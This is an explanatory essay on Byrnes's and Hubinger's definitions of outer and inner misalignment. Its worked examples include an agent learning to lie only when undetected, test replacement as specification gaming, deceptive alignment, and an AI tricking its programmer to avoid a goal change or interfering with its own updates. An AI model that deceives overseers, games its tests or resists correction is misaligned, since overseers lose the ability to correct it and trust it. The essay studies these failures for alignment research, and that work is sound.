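Byrnes also has a simpler way of sorting failures for agents with *behaviour-only reward*. Byrnes (2025) calls this reward "behaviorist" in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, and defines it as reward that depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world, never on what the agent is thinking. Examples include rewards for winning at chess or balancing a pole, and the usual reward for training chatbots on human preferences, where a separate model scores the chatbot's text. Curiosity rewards are one of the few exceptions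 in AI research.

Suppose that the designers wanted an agent that tries to do X and got one that tries to do something else. With behaviour-only reward, Byrnes sorts what went wrong in training as follows:

| What the agent did | Its reasons | Reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong thing | Any | High | Outer |
| The right thing | Any | Low | Outer |
| The right thing | Wrong | High | Inner |
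| The wrong thing | Right | Low | Inner |

The last row is the least obvious. An agent might try to help its user, make an honest mistake and lose reward. The penalty is correct as a judgement of the behaviour, but the agent may learn from it that helping is bad.

Byrnes draws the line here because a reward function that depends only on behaviour can't take the agent's reasons into account. If a reward function already rewards behaviour exactly to the extent that it is right, any other behaviour-only function would reward some wrong behaviour or fail to reward some right behaviour, and it seems that this could only make things worse. If the agent still acquires the wrong motivation, the designers should look for a fix elsewhere, for example in the training environment. The argument doesn't apply to rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts, since designers could then withhold reward from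 good behaviour with bad motives.

A reward that is slightly wrong as a description of what designers want may still produce a better agent, so "could only make things worse" is a little too strong. For example, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps because an agent rewarded only for the final result learns slowly or not at all. But designers can use the sorting to find out whether the scores they gave in training were correct, and they can often check that without understanding how the agent works internally.

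### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Byrnes treats outer misalignment as nearly the same as specification gaming, and inner misalignment as nearly the same as goal misgeneralization. "Specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization" were already common terms among reinforcement learning researchers.

In a well-known case of specification gaming, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners got a high score by spinning in circles while on fire, collecting points instead of finishing the race. If a reward function gives points for code that passes a set of tests, an agent can earn the points by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Both are outer failures by Byrnes's definition, because in each case the reward function gives a high score to behaviour the designers don't want.

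*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) contrasts specification gaming, where the designers' specification is flawed, with cases where a system pursues an undesired goal even though the specification is correct. In the second kind of case, according to *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna et al., 2022), the system's capabilities generalize to new situations but its goal does not generalize as desired. The maze agent that skilfully finds its way to red objects is an example.

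For agents with a critic, Byrnes traces this to the value function, whose estimates are unreliable for plans unlike any the agent has considered. Shah, Varma and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as a kind of robustness failure for learning algorithms in general, so their term also covers systems without a value function.

Outer and inner misalignment don't correspond exactly to specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes specification gaming, reward hacking, Goodhart's law and outer misalignment as nearly synonymous. (Goodhart's law is the observation that optimizing a measure of what you want gives you a lot of the measure and often little of what you want.) Goal misgeneralization requires competence, while Byrnes's definition of inner misalignment covers any disagreement between the value function and the reward. The agent that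 moved back and forth between two squares forever because it overrated one of them is inner misaligned by his definition, but it would be odd to describe it as competently pursuing the wrong goal.

### An agent that learns not to get caught

Byrnes often returns to one example: a penalty for lying can look exactly like a penalty for getting caught lying. A very small value function shows what follows from this:

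V(plan) = w₁ × lied + w₂ × caught

Here "lied" is 1 if the agent lies and 0 if it doesn't, and "caught" is 1 if the overseer catches the lie and 0 otherwise. Each plan takes a single step, so the return equals the reward. Both weights start at 0. In training, the overseer catches every lie, and the agent gets a reward of −1 for each lie and 0 for each honest answer.

After each plan, the agent adds η × δ to the weight of every feature that was present, where η is 0.25 and δ is the error r − V.

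After the first lie, the error is −1 and both weights fall to −0.25. The agent's estimate for a caught lie is now −0.5, so the error after the second lie is −0.5 and both weights fall to −0.375. After the third lie, they fall to about −0.44. Both weights approach −0.5. At that point the estimate for a caught lie is −1, so the error is zero and learning stops.

Any two weights that add up to −1 would have fitted the training data equally well. With −1 on "lied" and 0 on "caught", the agent would penalize lying itself, while with the weights swapped it would penalize only getting caught. Both weights ended up at −0.5 because they started at 0 and every lie changed them by the same amount.

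The agent has never told a lie that went undetected. It values such a lie at −0.5, since only the first feature is present. The reward for it would be 0, because the reward function penalizes only lies that the overseer catches. The designer considers an undetected lie as bad as any other and so values it at −1.

Both kinds of failure are present, and they partly cancel. The reward function is too lenient towards undetected lies, and the value function wrongly predicts that they will be penalized. As a result, the agent still prefers honest answers, which it values at 0. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes says the two kinds of error could in theory cancel out completely, but he thinks this is unlikely and sees no reason to expect it from their proposal.

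Now suppose the agent tells one undetected lie, perhaps as random exploration. It gets a reward of 0 but had predicted −0.5, so the error is +0.5. Only "lied" was present, so w₁ rises to −0.375 while w₂ stays at −0.5.

| Plan | Value before | Value after one undetected lie | Value in the long run | Reward | Worth to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie that the overseer catches | −1 | −0.875 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
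| Undetected lie | −0.5 | −0.375 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The update moved the estimate for an undetected lie closer to the reward, from 0.5 away to 0.375, and further from the designer's judgement, from 0.5 away to 0.625. The estimate for a caught lie became slightly worse, but the sum of the squared errors still fell from 0.25 to about 0.16. By Byrnes's definitions, the update improved the agent's inner alignment while moving its values away from what the designer intended.

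If the agent keeps telling lies of both kinds, the weights approach 0 for "lied" and −1 for "caught", the only pair that predicts both rewards correctly. The value function is then perfectly accurate, but it assigns the same value to an honest answer and a lie that nobody will notice, so any small benefit from lying would make the agent prefer the lie. Byrnes makes the same point about wireheading, where an update can improve an agent's predictions but still be bad because it makes the agent more eager to tamper with its own reward signal.

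The two-weight model is far simpler than a real agent's value function, which would have a vast number of unlabelled inputs, but the argument it illustrates doesn't depend on those details. As long as the overseer misses some lies, a rule against getting caught predicts the rewards better than a rule against lying.

Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning agents readily learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions help to predict reward. For example, MuZero's value function can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. Simplicity could favor the rule "never lie" if there were no evidence either way, but this agent's undetected lies have gone unpunished.

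The designers might also set traps, in which the agent seems to have a safe opportunity to lie but the overseer is watching. Suppose that the weights have reached 0 and −1 and the agent falls for a trap, expecting 0 and getting −1. If the error is attributed to the plan as the agent conceived it, a lie that nobody would notice, then w₁ falls to −0.25 and the agent becomes more averse to lying in general. If the error is attributed to what actually happened, a lie that the overseer caught, then the value function was already correct, and only the world model needs to be updated, so that the agent can recognize traps.

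Byrnes expects the agent to learn to recognize traps. He compares it to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell. The comparison is persuasive for an agent that can tell a trap from a real opportunity, but less so for one that can't, because temporal-difference learning lowers the value of whatever came just before a bad surprise, including the decision to lie. Traps probably do more to shape a weak agent's values than a strong one's.

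Another option is to stop the updates at the right moment. An agent frozen with both weights at −0.5 would keep avoiding undetected lies. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, thinks that blocking selected updates can help against specification gaming, but that switching off all such learning after a set time is too crude. Limiting updates also leaves the agent's desires dependent on what it happened to experience before the updates stopped, and the agent has to extend its old concepts to new situations with less correction from the reward function.

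### Where the value function goes wrong

The lying agent is a case of what Byrnes calls ambiguity in the reward signal, in which many value functions fit the rewards received so far but differ on everything else. If a person rewards an agent by pressing a button, the agent might come to value the person's approval, the pressing of the button by that person, or the pressing of the button by anyone. Two versions of "being helpful" might match on every request in training but differ on whether to brainwash the user. Wanting the reward signal for its own sake is consistent with any history of rewards.

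An agent can also misjudge what caused a reward, which Byrnes calls a credit assignment failure. If a woman punches a man in the stomach and he mistakes her for her identical twin, he may be nervous around the twin afterwards. Superstitions arise in a similar way. In these cases the reward is accurate, but it changes the value of the wrong thing.

Credit can only go to concepts the agent already has. At the start of training it has none, so its earliest rewards can't teach it to value honesty or anything else the designers have in mind. It may acquire a better concept later, but by then a cruder one may predict the rewards well enough to leave no error to learn from. In the lying example, if a new feature were added after both weights had reached −0.5, its weight would stay at zero as long as the overseer caught every lie.

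The agent's concepts can change even after its values seem settled. Suppose its goal is to do what its user wants. At first it pictures the user as a single rational agent with consistent wishes. Later it learns more psychology and finds that the user's wishes contradict each other and vary with the situation. Its goal may still be to do what the user wants, but it is no longer clear what that refers to. Byrnes uses the established term *ontological crisis* for this, and stresses that nobody can predict when one will occur. An agent might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book, become convinced that everything has a mind, and stop valuing humans more than rocks.

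Finally, the agent can influence its own learning. It might value obeying the law without wanting to have that value. It would then have a reason to change its motivation, either by editing its code or by controlling what it thinks about when rewards arrive, so that the credit goes to other thoughts. Byrnes guesses that agents will more often want to keep their values, since an agent that wants to obey the law can see that it will obey more if it continues to want this. But an agent with the wrong values has the same reason to keep them, and the value function starts out random, so it has to change a great deal.

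Early in training, designers would therefore rely on the agent being too incompetent to interfere with the updates. Later, they hope, it will understand the updates and want them to continue. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can realistically make interference impossible for a very intelligent agent, so safety depends on the agent coming to want the updates to continue before it becomes able to interfere with them.

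An earlier list in *My AGI Threat Model* also included conflicts between desires. A reward function meant to produce a balance of motives could produce competing ones, and the agent might act on one of them to suppress the rest, as a dieter might throw out sweets while he isn't hungry.

Many errors in the value function correct themselves once the agent acts on them, as the false 1.5 in the column of squares did. In discussions of his work, Byrnes has argued that critics therefore tend to overstate goal misgeneralization in agents that never stop learning. He makes an exception for actions that the agent can't undo, such as copying itself to other computers or editing its reward function. The other exception is options that the agent deliberately avoids, because it never gets evidence that it has underrated them. The agent that valued undetected lies at −0.5 was in this position until it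 happened to try one, which left its designer worse off.

### Why a perfect reward function isn't enough

Suppose a programmer somehow wrote a reward function that always matched the designer's judgement. In the lying example, every lie would then earn −1, whether or not the overseer noticed. But if the agent told only lies that the overseer caught, it would receive the same rewards in training as before. Its weights would again settle at −0.5 each, so it would value an undetected lie at −0.5 rather than −1. The perfect reward function would do better than the flawed one only after the agent had told an undetected lie. The error would then be −0.5, and w₁ would fall to −0.625 instead of rising.

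A critic who debated the definitions with Byrnes online doubted that any inner problem would remain. The critic imagined an all-knowing oracle that could rate each possible action by what the designer would want on full reflection. The agent could explore a little and then always take the action the oracle rated highest, so its own estimates would no longer matter.

Byrnes replied that nobody can rate an action without knowing what the agent will do next. For example, whether "The" is a good first word for an AI's sentence depends on the rest of the sentence. He then described two ways of completing the thought experiment.

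In one, the agent takes small, reversible steps more or less at random and undoes each step that the oracle rejects. Byrnes agreed that this would work and would make inner alignment unnecessary. But the agent is no longer making plans, so all the intelligence is in the oracle.

In the other case, the agent does plan, and the oracle predicts its future behaviour as well as it can without reading the agent's thoughts. An agent with bad motives could then behave innocently for a long time and suddenly delete the oracle. So the agent's motives, which come from its value function, matter again.

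The reply is convincing for the agents Byrnes has in mind, whose plans are too long and too original for anyone to score in advance. A chess program that can search to checkmate is closer to the critic's case, because it can use the true result instead of an estimate. An engineer could try to imitate this elsewhere by having the planner apply the reward function to predicted outcomes. But the predictions would still come from a learned world model, so even a perfect reward function could end up scoring outcomes that won't happen.

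The critic dropped the oracle argument and accepted that it is useful to separate rewarding the wrong behaviour from everything else that can go wrong, but still objected to the name "inner alignment" because it suggests that once the reward is good enough, the agent just has to internalize it. The critic preferred not to name the remaining problem at all, and compared naming it to having a word for the whole problem of landing a person on the moon except the possibility that someone might actively steer the rocket in the wrong direction.

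The objection to the name has some force, because in the lying example the agent that completely internalized its reward function no longer minded lying. Byrnes agreed with most of the substance and kept his terms, but suggested that someone with this worry might prefer "goal misgeneralization".

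## How the parts of one definition map onto the other

In 2020, Byrnes compared the two senses of inner alignment in an online discussion of his work on the brain. In the *reward framing*, which he was using, outer alignment is a match between what people want and the reward function, and inner alignment is a match between the reward function and what the system is trying to do. In the *search framing*, which is how Byrnes read "Risks from Learned Optimization", someone searches over whole systems, each perhaps an agent together with its reward function, for the one that works best. Outer alignment is then a match between what people want and the search criterion, and inner alignment is a match between the search criterion and what the system is trying to do.

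Byrnes's summary fits some of the paper's cases better than others. In the usual reinforcement learning case, the search covers only a network's weights, and the base objective is the expected return. The reward function stays outside the network, so there is no bundle. But Hubinger and colleagues say that the base objective could be the negative of a loss, the discounted future reward or a fitness function, depending on the base optimizer. A search that uses a fitness function could select whole agents that come with their own reward functions, and Byrnes's summary is accurate for those.

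How much the two definitions differ depends on what the search covers. If it covers only a network's weights, the search criterion is little more than the reward function summed over time. If it also covers reward functions, the criterion can be entirely different from the reward function the search selects.

### Steered optimizers

*Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) uses the term *steered optimizer* for the kind of agent that the reward framing describes. Programmers write the agent's learning and planning algorithm and never reset or rewrite it while it runs. A second program, which in the simplest version is a reward function, monitors the agent and sends it signals that steer it towards the right goal.

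Programmers can't write the goal directly into the planner, which would be simpler, because the agent starts out without any concepts. Nothing in the agent refers to paperclips, for example, until it has learned what they are, so programmers who want paperclips have to steer it as it learns.

Rewards aren't the only way to steer an agent. Byrnes suggests that a person with tools for reading the agent's internal state could add or delete goals directly. The programmers could also build in a microphone and turn whatever concepts a spoken command activates into the agent's goals. An agent steered only in these ways would have no reward function, so the reward-based definition would need something else to compare the agent's goals with.

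### Three setups

The framings are easiest to compare on three kinds of system:

- A *hand-written planner* uses search code that programmers wrote and a value function that it learns from rewards. Byrnes's steered optimizers are of this kind.
- A *frozen policy* is a network that gradient descent trained for high expected return. Its weights no longer change.
- A *selected agent* has its own reward function and learns from it, but an outer process chose the whole agent, including the reward function, by some further criterion.

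| Setup | Outer gap, reward framing | Inner gap, reward framing | Outer gap, search framing | Inner gap, search framing | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | Intention and reward function | Return and value function | Intention and expected return | Expected return and value function | Nearly always |
| Frozen policy | Intention and reward function | Return and whatever the network is trying to do | Intention and expected return | Expected return and mesa-objective, if the network searches | Usually, if the network searches |
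| Selected agent | Intention and the agent's reward function | Return and value function | Intention and selection criterion | Selection criterion and the objective the agent plans with | Often not |

Under the search framing, the hand-written planner has an inner gap, even though a mesa-optimizer is supposed to be a search that training found and programmers wrote this one. Hubinger and colleagues call such designs *hard-coded optimization*. In one version, training produces a model that predicts the base objective, and a hand-written search looks for actions that the model rates highly. They still call this system a mesa-optimizer, with the learned model as its objective.

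Hubinger and colleagues see an advantage in training a model to predict reward, because its bad predictions get corrected even if they lead to good behaviour. When training selects a policy by its behaviour, a false belief can survive if it happens to produce good behaviour, as with the robot that cleans because it believes that dirt ceases to exist in the vacuum cleaner. But Hubinger and colleagues don't think that training a model to predict reward guarantees alignment, since many models fit the training data equally well and make different predictions outside it. Byrnes calls this remaining problem inner misalignment, so the two framings describe the same problem for this setup.

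For the frozen policy, the answer depends on which version of the reward framing one uses. Byrnes's current definition compares the reward function with a value function, and a frozen policy may not have one. His 2020 wording, "what the system is trying to do", covers any system with a goal. Under that wording, a maze agent that searches for routes to red objects is an inner failure in both framings. If the agent has only a habit of turning towards red, there is no inner gap in the search framing, and the reward framing applies only to the extent that a habit counts as trying.

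The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the selected agent. Suppose designers want a robot that leaves a building when an alarm sounds. They generate 500 random reward functions, train an agent with each one, and keep the agent that gets out most often in tests. The exits in the test buildings are all brightly lit. The selected agent's reward function rewards standing in bright light, and its value function predicts those rewards perfectly. In a new building, the robot walks into a well-lit storeroom and stays there.

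Under the reward framing, this is an outer failure, because the reward function gives reward for light and the designers wanted the robot to leave the building. There is no inner failure, since the value function matches the reward function. Under the search framing, it is an inner failure, because the designers selected for leaving the building, which is what they wanted, but got an agent that pursues light.

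The selected agent involves four things that can differ from their neighbours:

intention → selection criterion → reward function → value function

Under both definitions, a mismatch between the intention and the selection criterion is outer misalignment, and a mismatch between the reward function and the value function is inner misalignment. The definitions differ only in how they classify a mismatch between the selection criterion and the reward function, which is outer under the reward-based definition and inner under the search-based one.

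The two framings can classify a robot differently even when it works as intended. Suppose the designers had carelessly selected for opening as many doors as possible, but the winning reward function happened to reward leaving the building, which is what they wanted. The robot has neither an outer nor an inner failure under the reward framing, but it has both under the search framing, where they cancel out.

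In practice, a hand-written planner can turn into something like a selected agent. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes how researchers usually debug reinforcement learning agents. They train one, and if they don't like what it does, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. After a few dozen rounds, they have in effect slowly searched over reward functions and kept the one whose agent looked best to them, even if they wrote every version by hand.

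### What training optimizes besides the reward

Even without a search over reward functions, the reward function differs from the quantity that training optimizes. The definition in Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* originally compared the value function with the reward function. The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that the two should differ. If an agent gets a reward for being high up, a spot near the top of a slide brings a high reward now but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes agreed and revised the definition to compare the value function with the sum of the rewards.

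Training a frozen policy adds further differences, the simplest of which is discounting. Suppose an agent can use only one of two doors. The near door is two steps away and gives a reward of 1, while the far door is ten steps away and gives a reward of 2. The designers want the agent to use the far door.

| Discount factor | Near door | Far door | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99² × 1 ≈ 0.98 | 0.99¹⁰ × 2 ≈ 1.81 | Far |
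| 0.9 | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 | 0.9¹⁰ × 2 ≈ 0.70 | Near |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a perfectly trained agent goes to the wrong door. Under the search framing this is an outer failure, because the base objective, the expected discounted return, is higher for the near door. The failure is hard to classify under the reward framing, because the reward function correctly gives a higher reward for the far door, and a value function that predicts the discounted return would also be correct. The sensible fix is to count the discount factor as part of what the designers specified and call the failure outer, but the definition as written, "a match between intention and reward function", doesn't include the discount factor.

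Designers also often add an *entropy bonus*, a payment for spreading probability over several actions, so that the agent keeps exploring. Training then maximizes

E[G] + β × H(π)

where H(π) measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and β sets the size of the bonus. Take a single choice between a door that pays 1 and a door that pays 0. With β = 0.5, the best policy picks the worthless door about 12% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about once in 22,000 choices.

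An agent that picks the worthless door 12% of the time may have no goal other than reward, and its estimates of each door's reward may be exact. If the bonus counts as part of the base objective, the agent is optimal and the designers chose a poor objective. If the base objective is the expected return alone, the agent is suboptimal but isn't pursuing any other goal. Designers can often avoid the problem by having the frozen policy always take its most probable action.

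*Surrogate losses* are a more technical complication. Gradient descent can't adjust weights by looking at the expected return directly, so programmers give it a formula whose slope points in roughly the right direction. In a simple actor-critic method, the formula for one action is

loss = −δ × log π(a | s)

where δ is the temporal-difference error, treated as a fixed number. If an action turned out badly and δ is −1, the loss is about −0.7 when the action has a probability of 0.5, and about −4.6 when it has a probability of 0.01. It keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero. Nobody wants the lowest possible value of this formula. It is useful only for one small step, after which the program collects new data and calculates new errors.

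Read literally, the 2019 definition of the base objective could refer to the surrogate loss. On AXRP, Hubinger described outer alignment as aligning human goals with the loss function. Using the loss as the base objective works for an image classifier, where it measures how wrong the classifier's labels are. For reinforcement learning, the expected return is the better choice, because the small steps are meant to increase it and because a low surrogate loss is weak evidence that the agent performs well.

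These differences are much smaller than the one in the storeroom example. But anyone who calls a failure outer or inner has to say whether the reference point is the reward for one step, the discounted return or the full quantity that training optimizes.

### What else changes with the setup

Researchers who study a frozen policy have to find out whether it contains a search. In the Sokoban experiments, this took probes, edits to the network's activity and close study of its weights. The programmers of a steered optimizer know that it searches because they wrote the search. They designed it to form goals, but they don't know by default which goals it has at a given moment.

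Byrnes expected a search over algorithms to need millions of training episodes, while a steered optimizer might need only one very long episode, or a few dozen once the programmers have finished debugging. He also expected that, without special tools, nobody would be able to understand an algorithm found by search. Researchers have since understood much of one, though in a small network that plays a simple game. A steered optimizer starts in a simple state that its programmers understand, and becomes harder to understand as its model of the world grows. But its value function is a separate component, so programmers can give it a plan and check the value it assigns.

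A frozen policy doesn't change, so if researchers test it thoroughly in March, the results still apply to its weights in June. An agent that keeps learning may have changed its goals by then, for better or worse, because its reward function continues to act on it. Demski doubted that developers would build such agents. He observed in 2021 that even in reinforcement learning, developers now mostly trained first and deployed later. Another reader of *My AGI Threat Model* replied that updating and redeploying a system often enough has much the same effect as continual learning. That seems right over months, but not over a single afternoon, when an agent could do something irreversible.

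Whether training ends also affects when a misaligned agent would stop cooperating. A system has reason to pretend to share its training objective only if it expects the threat of modification to end. For a frozen policy, the threat ends when training does, but for a steered optimizer it ends only if the agent finds a way to stop the updates. One reader suggested to Byrnes that this could be good news, because a misaligned steered optimizer would want to remove the steering as soon as possible and might make a clumsy attempt while it was still weak. Byrnes replied that he wouldn't rely on this, because the agent might take a long time to understand how the steering works, and by then it might be capable enough to plan around it. He was unsure which kind of system was more likely to give an early warning.

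### AlphaGo's search

In his 2020 comparison, Byrnes thought that neither sense of inner alignment really applied to mainstream systems of the time. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, didn't seem to him to plan towards goals. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does plan, but it uses a tree search that its programmers wrote by hand, so he saw no risk that the planning would serve any goal except the one they had coded.

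That is true of the search code, but the search also relies on a network's estimates of who will win. Suppose the network gives one move a 70% chance of winning and another 60%, but the first loses by force and the second wins. A short search will choose the losing move. By Byrnes's current definition, this is inner misalignment because the value function doesn't match the reward the move will bring.

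If AlphaGo plays a losing move because its network overrates the resulting position, most Go players would call the move a mistake. How to classify the mistake depends on whether a learned estimate is part of a system's goal or one of its beliefs. If the goal is "reach positions that the network rates highly", AlphaGo has the wrong goal. If the goal is to win, and the network supplies beliefs about which positions win, AlphaGo has the right goal and a false belief. Under Hubinger's 2020 definitions, acting on that false belief would be a failure of capability robustness, not of inner alignment.

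When AlphaGo misjudges a losing move, the mistake is better described as a false belief about reward than as a wrong goal, because more search time can correct it. A search that follows the move to the end of the game will find the loss, and the coded result then overrides the network's estimate. Outside games, a search can rarely reach a coded result, so the distinction between a wrong goal and a false belief about reward makes much less difference to what an agent does.

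### A learner inside the learned part

Byrnes has said that "mesa-optimizer" isn't a useful term for hand-written planners, because the programmers already supply the planning and learning. He agreed that a second agent with its own planning and learning could in principle form inside the parts that training fills in, if those parts could represent any program. But he expects them to be much narrower, built to answer questions about a model of the world and to update it.

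Demski thought this underestimated what networks learn. He had come to believe that *mesa-learning*, in which a trained network learns new things using a method it acquired in training, is practically inevitable for most tasks. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had convinced many researchers that a network trained on varied enough data will learn how to learn.

Hubinger and colleagues give some support to each side. They expect a hand-written search to reduce the benefit of learning another one, which favours Byrnes. But they also cite experiments in which networks trained by reinforcement learning on many different tasks appeared to learn a learning procedure, and could then handle new tasks without changes to their weights. They add that a model good enough to predict people may have to reproduce something like human judgement, including motives, and that a system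 could reuse these mechanisms for its own planning. A hand-written planner that works among people would need such a model.

Later evidence from games counts against a general claim that learned parts stay simple. Both the Sokoban network and Leela's chess network learned to look ahead. Leela is more like AlphaGo, because it also normally runs its network inside a hand-written search.

Looking ahead in chess is harmless, and neither network is a second agent with aims of its own. One reader of Byrnes's 2021 post described a possible harmful case. Suppose researchers train a model to predict which lemmas a mathematician would suggest, and use its suggestions to guide an automatic theorem prover. If the model contains an optimizer, it might suggest lemmas that serve the optimizer's ends instead of the most useful ones. In a hand-written planner, the equivalent would be a world model that skews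 its predictions to make the planner pick certain plans.

Under the reward framing, this would count as an ordinary error in the agent's estimates. That would be misleading, because more data normally reduces such errors, while a component with its own objective might predict accurately whenever anyone was checking. The search framing describes the case better if it is applied to the component alone, with accurate prediction as the base objective. So Byrnes's claim is reasonable for narrow learned parts, but developers who used one large general-purpose network as the world model would need both framings for the same agent.

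### Two meanings of deception

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger says deception is never an outer alignment problem. Byrnes says an agent with an unintended motivation may deceive people whether that motivation comes from an outer or an inner failure. They mostly mean different things by "deception".

Hubinger means deceptive alignment, in which a system acts as if it shares the base objective so that training won't change its own objective. The two objectives must differ, so this is an inner alignment problem if the system is a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise a failure of objective robustness. It can't be an outer alignment problem, because Hubinger's definition of outer alignment covers only models that perform perfectly, which excludes a model that performs badly once it stops pretending.

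Byrnes means that the agent misleads people. In his example, an AI wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to give it a different goal. The AI predicts that allowing this would make a cure less likely and that tricking the programmer would let it carry on, so it prefers the trick. The agent only needs a long-term goal that the programmer would want to change, whether it got that goal by correctly learning from a bad reward function or by learning the wrong thing from a good one. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he uses "scheming" for an AI that pretends to be cooperative while secretly looking for opportunities to do something terrible.

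Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, keeps the two ideas apart. It defines *strategic deception* as attempting to cause false beliefs in others in order to bring about some outcome, and treats deceptive alignment separately. Either one can occur without the other:

| Case | Strategic deception | Deceptive alignment | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent lies whenever it won't be caught, because its reward function penalizes only lies that the overseer catches | Yes | No | Outer |
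| An agent on a grid goes to corner A in training so that it can go to corner B later, with nobody watching | No | Yes | Inner |
| An agent hides its real aim from its overseers until they stop training it | Yes | Yes | Inner |
| A poker program bluffs, as its designers intended | Yes | No | None |

The lying agent in the first row is the clearest case of the apparent contradiction. It deceives people because of an outer alignment failure, as Byrnes says can happen. But it isn't deceptively aligned, because its objective is exactly what the reward function rewards, and it isn't hiding a different one during training.

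Even after we distinguish the different meanings, the two framings can still classify a selected agent differently. Suppose the light-seeking robot can predict that its designers will delete any candidate that stays indoors. It leaves every test building, including the dark ones, so that it can spend years in bright rooms afterwards. Hubinger would call this deceptive alignment, and therefore an inner failure, because the robot's objective differs from the criterion that selected it. Under the reward framing, the deception comes from an outer failure, because the robot's value function agrees with a reward function that rewards the wrong thing.

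## Natural selection, brains and reward functions that are found by search

The light-seeking robot is an invented example of a selected agent, one that learns from its own reward function but got that function from an outer search. People are a real example, and Byrnes calls the human brain the obvious case of a system that fits both framings. Natural selection searched over whole brains for hundreds of millions of years, and each brain learns over its lifetime from reward signals that it generates itself. Within each brain, some evolved circuits steer what the rest learns to want.

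Writers on alignment often say that humans are "inner misaligned". The phrase has two meanings because humans have two loops, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the other.

### Fitness, innate reward and wants

*Genetic fitness* is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including copies passed on by the relatives it helps. Natural selection keeps some brains and not others based on genetic fitness, but nothing in the brain measures it.

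*Innate reward* comes from the brain's built-in drives. In the discussion of *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the examples of eating when hungry, which is good, suffocation and pain, which are bad, and social instincts.

A person's *wants* are what they have learned to plan for, such as finishing a degree. In Byrnes's example, someone tries a new food and finds it delicious. They now have a new goal, and may switch grocery stores to get the food again. Neuroscience has not settled whether his theory of the brain is right, but psychologists have long distinguished between innate and learned rewards.

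Contraception is the standard example of wants that conflict with fitness. Hubinger and colleagues mention a decision not to have children as a possible case. Evolution produced brains that make plans for their own objectives, and in new circumstances those plans can be very bad for fitness. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that such a failure, which depends on circumstances our ancestors never met, is an inner alignment failure. A couple who use contraception needn't be in conflict with their innate rewards, since sex is still rewarding. The mismatch is mostly between fitness and the reward function.

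Byrnes's example of wants that conflict with innate reward is a person who won't try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. He imagines that an all-powerful alien wanted people to take this drug, so it designed the brain to detect the drug's chemical signature and make the person want more. The design is decent and sometimes works, but a person who understands it can defeat it by never taking the first dose. Byrnes adds that practically every productivity trick is a way of manipulating one's own future rewards.

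The two comparisons can give opposite verdicts on the same behaviour:

| What the person does | Fits innate reward? | Fits genetic fitness? |
|---|---|---|
| Eats when hungry | Yes | Yes |
| Has sex with contraception | Mostly | No |
| Refuses an addictive drug | No | Usually |
| Goes on a hunger strike | No | No |

In the third row, refusing the drug is an inner failure only if taking it would bring more innate reward in total, as it might if its only ill effect were a craving for more. The comparison is with the return, so if addiction leads to years of illness and misery, a person who refuses may be predicting the return correctly.

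People protect only some of their wants from innate reward. Byrnes says that if making the world a better place ever stopped feeling fulfilling, he would want to alter his brain so that it felt fulfilling again, but it doesn't disturb him that he might stop enjoying chocolate. One reader replied that, for selfish pleasures, later experience is a better guide than a present guess about what will feel good. A designer who hopes that an agent will accept correction from its reward function is hoping that the agent will be as untroubled by the possible loss of any of its goals as Byrnes is by the possible loss of his taste for chocolate.

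Evolution also had no designer, so the outer gap in the search framing, between what a designer intends and the selection criterion, doesn't exist for humans.

Evolution may be a less useful comparison for predicting AI than learning within a lifetime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that "in the only case we know about", optimizing for genetic fitness failed to produce minds that pursue it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner replies that there are billions of other cases, in slightly different learning setups. Each person's values develop under that person's reward circuitry, and people come to care about things other than reward. Turner also argues that learning within a lifetime resembles AI training more closely than evolution does, since both make small, local updates based on reward and prediction. Brains differ from neural networks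 in many ways, but evolution differs from neural networks even more in nearly all of them.

Turner is probably right about the resemblance, but there is less evidence than the number of lifetimes suggests. People share nearly all their genes, so they have similar reward functions and learning algorithms. Billions of lifetimes therefore show what one design does in many environments, and are much weaker evidence about the systems AI developers would build, which would have a different reward function.

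### A search for the best reward function

The gap between fitness and innate reward also has a formal version, which needs no biology. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function a designer should give an agent if the designer will judge it by a separate measure of fitness. Researchers now call this the *optimal reward problem*:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

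Here r is a reward function from some set of candidates. The agent spends its life in a randomly drawn environment, learning from r, and h is the complete history of that life. F assigns h a fitness score, which the agent never receives. The best reward function, r*, is the one whose agents have the highest average fitness.

One search is nested inside another. The outer search looks for a reward function that works across many environments, and the inner search, which is the agent's own learning, looks for good behaviour in the agent's single environment.

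Their first experiment uses a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. The corners stay the same throughout a lifetime but differ from one lifetime to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so the agent has to keep going back for water.

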